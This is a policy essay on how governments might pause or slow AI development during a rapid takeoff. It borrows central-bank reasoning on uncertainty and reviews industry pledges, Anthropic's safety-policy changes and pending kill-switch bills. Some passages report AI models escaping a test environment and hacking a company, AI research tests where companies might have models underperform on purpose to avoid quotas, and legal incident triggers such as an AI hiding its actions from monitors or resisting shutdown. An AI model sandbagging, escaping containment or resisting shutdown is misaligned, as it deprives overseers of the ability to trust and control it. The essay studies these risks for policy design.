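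The monthly ceiling also guarantees less safety than it seems to. If the danger stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. The total under Gan's plan is only 8% because the danger stays well below the ceiling for most of that time. A government that wanted to promise safety would do better to limit the total risk over the takeoff.

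A government can make either kind of promise together with a deadline without knowing exactly how productive safety research is, as long as it can rule out the values that are too low. But nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so no government could honestly make both promises today.

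## Should the first response be small or large?

A government that decides to act on signs of a takeoff could start with a modest slowdown and tighten it later, or start with a pause. Central banks face a similar choice when they set interest rates. They raise rates to cool an overheating economy and cut them to revive a weak one, but never know exactly how strong the effect will be. Economists have argued for almost 60 years about whether this uncertainty calls for smaller or larger steps.

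### Why uncertainty favors a smaller dose

In 1967, the economist William Brainard showed that policymakers who are unsure how well a measure works should usually use less of it. Suppose inflation is heading for *x* points above its target. Each unit of the measure lowers inflation by *b* points on average, with a variance of *s*² around that average. A central bank that applies a dose *d* and wants the smallest average squared miss should minimize

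(*x* − *bd*)² + *s*²*d*²

The first part is the square of the average miss. The second is the extra spread in the results, which grows with the dose. The best dose is *bx*/(*b*² + *s*²), while a bank that knew the effect exactly would use *x*/*b*. Therefore

best dose ÷ full-certainty dose = *b*²/(*b*² + *s*²)

If *b* is 1 and *s* is 0.5, the bank should use 1/1.25, or 80%, of the full-certainty dose.

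For example, suppose inflation is ten points too high, and each unit of the bank's measure lowers it by either 0.5 or 1.5 points, with equal probability. A dose of 10 leaves inflation five points too high or five points too low, for an average squared miss of 25. A dose of 8 leaves it six points too high or two points too low, for an average squared miss of 20. The smaller dose falls two points short on average, but the bank accepts this because the result varies less.

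Other kinds of uncertainty don't necessarily call for a smaller response. Barlevy (2009), in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, explains that events outside a central bank's control add the same uncertainty to the outcome whatever the bank does, so they give it no reason to respond less strongly. But when data are poor, as Batini, Martin and Salmon (1999) point out in *Monetary policy and uncertainty*, an apparent rise in output and inflation might come from strong demand, a change in supply or a measurement error. Each calls for a different response, so the best compromise may be a smaller one.

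Williams (2013), in *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, estimated how much Brainard's result matters in practice. In US data from 1960 to 2012, the average effect of interest rates on output was a little over twice its standard deviation, which makes the best response 83% as large as it would be if the effect were certain. For the Federal Reserve's bond purchases, which had begun only a few years before the paper, the average effect was about equal to its standard deviation, which makes the best response 50% as large. Williams advises using interest rates first, because their effects are better understood, and buying bonds only when interest rates have reached their limit.

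A partial response can still be large. In Williams's simulations, the best policy after the 2008 financial crisis was years of heavy stimulus. A policy that ignored uncertainty was expected to do about 70% more harm than the best policy, but it would have been the better choice if the uncertainty had been less than 60% as large as he estimated.

### When caution backfires

Brainard's result can reverse when nobody knows how long a problem will last. Söderström (2002) showed in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* that a central bank unsure about the persistence of inflation may do better to respond more strongly. Any inflation the bank leaves untreated might fade or grow, so leaving less makes future inflation more predictable.

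A simple example shows both effects. Suppose the bank's loss is the square of the dose, which represents the harm to jobs, plus the square of next year's remaining inflation. Untreated inflation carries over unchanged on average, but the standard deviation of the carryover may be as large as the average. The table gives the best dose as a share of the dose expected to remove all the inflation.

| | Effect of the measure known | Effect uncertain (*b* = 1, *s* = 0.5) |
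|---|---|---|
| **Persistence known** | 50% | 44% |
| **Persistence uncertain** | 67% | 57% |

Here, uncertainty about persistence outweighs uncertainty about the measure. If *s* were 1 instead of 0.5, the figure in the last cell would fall to 40%, and a cautious first response would be better.

In *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2010), Pinkwart traces the idea to Roger Craine's 1979 work and notes that Söderström's result holds only if the bank cares about output as well as inflation. In the example, too, a bank that knew the measure's effect and didn't mind the harm to jobs would remove all the inflation, however persistent it was.

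Maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst case, can also lead to larger steps. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a version of it from engineering for economic models. Batini and colleagues explain that Sargent's version can lead to stronger action because the main danger in it is that inflation will last longer than expected. Onatski and Stock found in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model of the U.S. Economy* (2000) that worst-case policies were stronger than ordinary ones in most but not all cases.

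Barlevy shows that worst-case planning can also lead policymakers to do nothing. In his version of Brainard's problem, they know only the range of effects that a measure might have. If each unit lowers inflation by between 0.5 and 1.5 points, they should use the full amount they would need if the effect were 1, the middle of the range. But if the range runs from −0.1 to 2.1, they shouldn't use the measure at all, because it might make things slightly worse. The advice can therefore change abruptly even when the middle of the range stays at 1.

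A third exception arises when interest rates are near zero. Central banks can't cut rates much below zero, because people would hold cash instead. In *Risk Management for Monetary Policy Near the Zero Lower Bound*, Evans, Fisher and colleagues (2015) argue that raising rates too soon is then worse than raising them too late. A bank that waits too long can raise rates further, but a bank that causes a recession by raising them too soon has little room to cut. In their simulations, this was a reason to delay the first increase by two or three quarters.

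Brainard's formula treats falling short and overshooting by the same amount as equally bad. If falling short is three times as bad, the best dose in the example with ten points of excess inflation rises from 8 to the full 10. If it is ten times as bad, the best dose is almost 14.

The limit on interest rates justifies acting early only if a stronger response today reduces what the central bank will have to do later. In Williams's model the limit never justifies acting early, because the bank can wait until it reaches the limit without making its later problem worse.

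### Insurance cuts and a late start

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed from 1987 to 2006, called his approach risk management. In *Risk and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2004), he argued that a central bank should weigh how bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it is. It might then choose a policy that looks slightly wrong for the most likely outcome but does much less damage if a different one occurs.

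In the fall of 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt, the Fed cut rates by three-quarters of a percentage point, although it expected satisfactory growth without a cut. It feared a small chance of a severe financial crisis and thought that guarding against one was worth a little extra inflation. No such crisis followed, and the Fed had reversed the cuts by the end of 1999. Nobody can tell whether the cuts prevented a crisis, but the episode shows that a central bank can guard against an unlikely crisis without doing much harm when it can soon undo the policy.

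The Fed did something similar in 2003, when it lowered rates to 1% partly to guard against falling prices that most of its models did not predict. Some economists later blamed those low rates for feeding the housing boom that ended in the 2008 crisis. If they are right, the precaution did far more harm than was apparent at the time.

In 2019, the Fed cut rates by a quarter point three times between July and October, while unemployment was near its lowest in half a century. In *Challenges for Monetary Policy*, a speech that August, Fed chair Jerome Powell described an economy in a favorable place but facing significant risks (Powell, 2019). The pandemic arrived within months, so it is hard to tell from these cuts whether insurance was necessary. The cuts also left the Fed with less room to cut in March 2020, when it lowered rates to almost zero.

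Greenspan's critics complained that risk management gave officials too much discretion and was hard to explain, and some wanted the Fed to follow a simple rule. He replied that simple rules fail in crises such as the 1987 stock market crash. He had a point, but so did his critics, because officials can defend almost any decision as insurance if they never say how likely or how bad the danger is.

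Powell (2018), in *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy*, compared Brainard's cautious advice to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine of unknown strength. He also gave two cases where doing too little does more harm than doing too much. One is when a central bank is trying to avoid a severe event, such as a financial crisis or a long period with rates stuck near zero. The other is when people begin to doubt that inflation will return to normal, since a weak response could confirm their doubts.

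Powell also described a case where waiting worked. From mid-1996, many Fed officials thought unemployment was low enough to push up inflation. Greenspan repeatedly persuaded them to wait one more meeting for clearer signs, and the Fed raised rates only once in more than two years. Inflation fell. Powell thinks waiting was fairly safe because people trusted the Fed to control inflation. People trusted it much less in the 1970s, when officials relied on overly optimistic estimates of how low unemployment could safely go and let inflation build.

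The Fed waited again in 2021. US consumer prices rose 5% in the year to May and 7% in the year to December. Fed officials expected most of the increase to fade as supply chains recovered, and they kept rates near zero until March 2022. Inflation peaked at 9.1% that June. The Fed raised rates by more than four percentage points in 2022, including four consecutive increases of three-quarters of a point.

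Officials disagreed about how long inflation would last, which is the kind of uncertainty Söderström studied. Starting earlier would probably have lowered the peak, but it is hard to say by how much because pandemic shortages and the war in Ukraine also raised prices. By mid-2023, inflation had fallen to about 3% without a recession. A central bank that started late could therefore catch up, at least while its main tool still worked and most people still trusted the bank.

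### How large should a first step on AI be?

Central banking is only an analogy for AI, but it helps separate the reasons for a small first step from the reasons for a large one. Nobody has tried pausing frontier development, so a pause is more like the bond purchases than a change in interest rates. If the standard deviation of its effect is at least as large as the average effect, the best response under Brainard's formula is at most half the size it would be if the effect were certain.

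People also disagree about whether a pause would help, since it might hand the lead to a careless rival. Under Barlevy's worst-case rule, that doubt alone would justify doing nothing. But his model leaves out the possibility that the problem grows if nobody acts, which is the main fear about a takeoff. If it is unclear whether the gains from automated research will compound or fade, Söderström's result favors a stronger response.

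Under the cost–loss rule, a government does nothing below the threshold credence and pauses above it. Under Brainard's approach, where governments can choose any degree of slowdown and large errors do disproportionately more harm than small ones, the response should rise gradually with credence. Suppose a real takeoff would call for a slowdown of 10 on some scale, and officials have a 30% credence that one is under way. If falling short and going too far are equally bad, the best slowdown is 3. If falling short is ten times as bad, the best slowdown is 8.1.

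Those answers assume that officials get only one chance to act. Suppose instead that they will learn the truth in six months and can then slow development further, up to some limit, and that waiting does no harm. The table uses invented numbers to show the best first step for different limits.

| Most that officials can add later | Best first step if both errors are equally bad | Best first step if falling short counts ten times as much |
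|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| 0 | 3 | 8.1 |

If officials will still be able to impose the whole slowdown in six months, they should wait. The less they will be able to add later, the more they should do now. A government losing leverage over AI companies is therefore like a central bank with interest rates near zero, because it may be unable to do enough if it starts late. Uncertainty about what a slowdown achieves is a reason for a smaller response. With *b* at 1 and *s* at 0.5, it would lower the 3 in the bottom row to 2.4.

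A small first step makes more sense while leverage is still rising, and a larger one once it is about to fall. Officials may not recognize when leverage is about to fall, so a first step they can quickly enlarge seems safer than one that would take a year to tighten.

### What central banks have that AI regulators lack

The Fed normally meets eight times a year, so waiting for one more meeting usually delays a decision by about six weeks, and the Fed can soon reverse a mistaken rate change. A government could not start and stop an AI pause that often, or recover so easily from a mistake in either direction.

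Central banks have decades of data, but even with 53 years of it, Williams found that the effect of interest rates was only about twice its standard deviation. No comparable record exists for pauses in AI development, so Brainard's formula can suggest a direction but can't supply a reliable number. Williams also leaves out what policymakers learn by acting. A modest slowdown might show how companies and foreign rivals respond, which would reduce uncertainty about the effect of a larger one.

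A small step might also do nothing. Brainard assumes that half the policy change has half the effect, which is reasonable for interest rates but less so for a partial slowdown of AI. Greenspan noticed a similar problem with stock market bubbles. The Fed raised rates by three percentage points in the year from February 1994, but stock prices only flattened, then climbed again once the increases ended. He suspected that the market looked stronger to investors because it had withstood the increases. AI investors might likewise take a weak slowdown as a sign that governments would never impose a serious one.

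The comparison with interest rates near zero is also weak because a national pause uses up the lead over rivals, so a month of delay used now may not be available later. A central bank that cuts rates to zero today can keep them there next year, so it gains little by holding cuts back. The argument for a large early step is therefore strongest if leverage will run out before the lead does. Otherwise, a smaller first step saves more of the lead for late in the takeoff, when each month of delay may improve safety more.

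## Can preparation make both mistakes cheaper?

Before they know whether a takeoff is under way, governments can prepare for a pause by training inspectors, drafting laws and developing ways to check that rivals have stopped. In the cost–loss formula, the threshold credence is *C*/(*eL*), so it falls if preparation lowers the cost of a pause (*C*) or increases the protection it provides (*e*). A lower *C* also reduces the harm of a false alarm.

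Suppose a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as an unprepared pause, and such a pause would cut the risk of catastrophe in a takeoff by 17.5 percentage points. The table shows the effect if preparation halves the harm from a pause, doubles the reduction in risk, or does both.

| | Harm of a false alarm | Risk removed in a takeoff | Threshold credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 1 | 17.5 points | 57% |
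| Half the cost | 0.5 | 17.5 points | 29% |
| Twice the protection | 1 | 35 points | 29% |
| Both | 0.5 | 35 points | 14% |

A pause does less harm if companies can keep serving customers during it, or if auditors can quickly recognize a false alarm and end it. A pause that starts sooner and covers more developers gives more protection.

Preparation can be worthwhile even for someone who would not pause today. Someone with a credence of 10% would not pause in any row of the table. But the strong sign from the earlier example has a 17% chance of appearing, and it would raise their credence to 47%. At that level, a government would pause only if it had prepared. Averaged over all outcomes, being able to respond to the sign is worth about 0.2, or a fifth of the loss from an unprepared pause.

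Preparation makes each false alarm less harmful but can make false alarms more common. In the same example, the prepared government has a 9% chance of pausing needlessly, while the unprepared one never pauses at all.

### What the main proposals would change

The proposal with the most industry support is also the vaguest. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't ask anyone to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of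 OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

Mowshowitz thinks the statement attracted so many people because they could sign it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or when to slow it down. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls it too soft. He argues that officials would close a bridge if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse.

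The AI Futures Project wrote its pacing proposals in response to the statement. It suggests starting with the easiest option and moving toward better but harder ones, choosing either the second or the third.

| Option | What companies must do | What the government needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Use all computing power to serve outside customers | Very little |
| Quotas | Reserve most computing power for customers and published safety research | Auditors who can check how companies use their chips |
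| Older models only | Keep the newest models out of AI research | Auditors who can recognize AI research |
| Risk cap | Stay below a set risk of catastrophe | Independent assessors whom the government trusts |

The group recommends testing all four, starting with a rule that companies spend 5% to 20% of their computing power on safety research. It also recommends choosing auditors and agreeing on their access in advance. Preparation could do even more to limit the disruption from an international pause. Without preparation, countries might have to shut down most of their AI chips because they could not check how rivals were using theirs. With the right equipment in data centers, they could keep running existing models and prove that they were not training new ones.

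The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, looks for measures that would be useful even if no takeoff comes. Its 23 recommendations include at least $84 million a year for CAISI (the government's AI testing center), a data center built so that outsiders can verify what its chips are doing, and better defenses against cyberattacks and epidemics. The CAISI budget would be less than 0.01% of what the nine big cloud companies are forecast to spend in 2026. But IFP also recommends tighter export controls, which reduce chipmakers' sales and might make China less willing to cooperate on verification, another of IFP's goals.

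IFP also worries about a panicked response. It expects that if serious harm occurs before governments have a plan, the public will demand action and politicians will choose crude measures, such as a ban on new data centers. This would make the response more damaging, whether the takeoff was real or a false alarm.

GovAI's September paper divides its recommendations into three groups. The first would give governments information from inside AI companies, including how they divide their research spending and whether AI makes high-stakes research decisions, so that governments could notice a takeoff sooner. The second would build ways to constrain a takeoff, such as tools for verifying international agreements. It would also clarify how military deterrence applies, so that one country's AI progress doesn't provoke an unexpected attack. The third would prepare society for the effects, for instance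 by giving citizens and courts ways to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI.

The third group reduces *L*, the harm a catastrophe would do, so it raises the threshold instead of lowering it. If emergency plans halved *L* in the bottom row of the first table, the threshold would rise from 14% to 29%. A pause would then be harder to justify because people would need it less.

Most of these proposals help a government start a pause or check that others are observing it. Only the safety quota and IFP's plan to move staff and computing power into safety research would help researchers use the time to make AI safer. Without progress on safety, even a well-organized pause might protect people very little.

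### Promises with a trigger

A conditional commitment is a promise to act if a particular thing happens. Anthropic says a commitment to pause must specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides whether those conditions are met. For example, a government might promise to pause AI development if outside auditors find that AI has doubled the pace of progress. It could lift the pause if the auditors later find that the alarm was false or that new safety measures work. The pause could also expire after six months unless the legislature renews it.

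Deciding early what would trigger a response can help people who disagree about takeoffs agree on a policy. IFP proposes that the government identify which kinds of automated research would be dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move resources into safety research or into products based on existing AI. Someone who thinks a takeoff is impossible gives up little by accepting such a rule, because they expect it never to apply.

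*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier scheme for pauses triggered by safety tests, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that AI companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But people find it easier to agree on the phrase "sufficiently dangerous" than on a way to measure the danger.

### How Anthropic changed its promise

Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

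Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the same reason. If one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic would then delay until its own protections were as good. Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are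 careless, which is when people are most likely to want a pause. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, though this doesn't oblige it to do so. On June 4 it became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Its pledge to slow down or pause if others verifiably did the same was worded cautiously ("we expect that we would").

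The June statement is an expectation, not a binding promise, and it depends on verification systems that nobody has built. Every company could make the same statement without any of them ever stopping. The statement is still useful because a company that has made it would find it embarrassing to refuse to stop once verification worked. It also gives governments a reason to pay for verification, since at least one leading developer has said what it would do in return.

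Anthropic had a reasonable argument for the February change, because a company that pauses alone may achieve little. But the change shows how weak a promise is when the company that made it can rewrite it. Anthropic's chief executive proposes changes to the policy, and its board approves them after consulting the trust that elects most of the board. Outside reviewers can publicly criticize Anthropic's risk reports but cannot order a pause.

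### Who decides that the trigger has been reached?

Anthropic had changed its triggers before. Its first policy required stronger protections once a model could copy itself and survive on its own. In October 2024, the company turned this trigger into a "checkpoint" that required only more testing and faster preparation, because it had decided that this level of capability did not call for the stronger protections. It may have been right, and keeping the old trigger would then have caused a false alarm, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a trigger for good reasons or because the old one was inconvenient.

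Vague triggers cause similar problems. In February 2026, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. But it said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. OpenAI also pledges in its policy to pause if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk. In July, two of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the episode might have reached that level, but OpenAI has not confirmed whether it did.

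Companies could also game a precise trigger. The AI Futures Project warns that they might make their models underperform on tests of AI research to avoid tighter quotas. It thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the models further on such tasks and using AI to search company records for signs of cheating. Under a quota that reserves computing power for customers, a company could sell access to another firm, have that firm generate training data, and then buy the data. The group would ban such purchases.

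An outside judge would solve part of the problem, although companies would lobby the judge too. Requiring several months' notice before anyone can loosen a trigger would also help, because a company could not rewrite the rule just as it was about to apply.

### The bills in Congress

Laws could make such triggers binding. As of December 4, 2026, members of Congress had proposed several bills that would let the government stop or slow AI companies, but the most ambitious were very new.

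| Bill | When the government could step in | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | After a serious incident has occurred | Introduced in the House in July; not on the House floor by mid-September |
| FRONTIER Act | When a model is dangerous, though the bill sets no binding safety standards | Revised House bill |
| MONITOR Act | Before release, since every advanced model would need approval | New Senate bill |
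| SAFE AI Act | When a model poses a serious and immediate danger | Discussion draft in the House |

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to shut down AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems. In a release from Lieu's office, a supporter notes that no law now guarantees that companies can do this. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million for each day it disobeyed. These incidents include a system causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage, hiding its actions from monitors, or resisting an order to shut down.

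This bill would make a shutdown quicker, but it is poorly suited to a takeoff because a company's research could accelerate sharply without any incident. The bill's definitions also focus on technology that a company sells to others, so they may not cover a model the company uses only for its own research.

The SAFE AI Act would be more useful against a takeoff. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and place its own evaluators inside companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it immediately, they would begin in mid-2028. By then AI may already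 have reached the Automated Coder milestone, for which members of the AI Futures Project give median dates from 2027 to 2030.

Earlier bills moved slowly. Eleven AI bills got through House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that senators expected no movement on Kennedy's kill-switch bill or Bernie Sanders's superintelligence ban. The White House has been quicker, and Hashim and colleagues report that its "SI Force" has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

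### When preparing replaces acting

Preparation is popular partly because it requires little sacrifice. Companies can endorse a request for tools without slowing down, and politicians can fund verification research without angering investors. But if preparation doubles the protection a pause provides and more than halves the chance of a pause happening in time, it leaves people less safe.

The AI Futures Project's trials are a partial answer, because a company that has to spend 5% of its computing power on published safety research is already giving something up. It would also help if a government announced the date by which its auditors will be in place and published a list of what it can't yet do.

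A weak law could also be worse than no law. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) says a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would arguably make it harder than it is now for the government to block a dangerous model. He also fears passing it would forestall stronger rules. Anyone who supports a bill as preparation should therefore check which existing powers it would remove.

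### How officials could misuse emergency powers

A government that can stop dangerous AI can also use that power to punish a company. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. An official with a kill switch for a company's AI could make a much more serious threat.

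But the government already restricts AI models, and Nolan says it does so with few rules and little transparency. A law that required evidence and allowed appeals could make abuse harder than it is now. The AI Kill Switch Act would do this only partly. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, and a company could challenge the order in a federal appeals court. A company could also ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime, and if the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The bill sets no expiry date for orders.

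The design of the rules also affects how easily officials can abuse them. The AI Futures Project notes that a quota on computing power applies to every company equally, and a bribed official who ignored a violation would be fairly easy to catch. A risk cap relies on assessors' judgment, so they could treat a disfavored company harshly and nobody could prove bias. The group still prefers the risk cap if governments can run it well, because it rewards companies for making AI safer, while a quota limits careful and careless companies alike.

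Standing powers could also make it easier to extend a pause forever. Suppose they raised from 1% to 3% the chance that a pause causes a loss as bad as a catastrophe. With *e* at 0.35, the threshold credence would rise by almost six percentage points. For someone whose threshold had fallen from 29% to 14% because of less harmful pauses, that would undo more than a third of the drop. Orders that expire unless Congress renews them would reduce this danger, but Congress might then let a pause lapse in the middle of a real takeoff.
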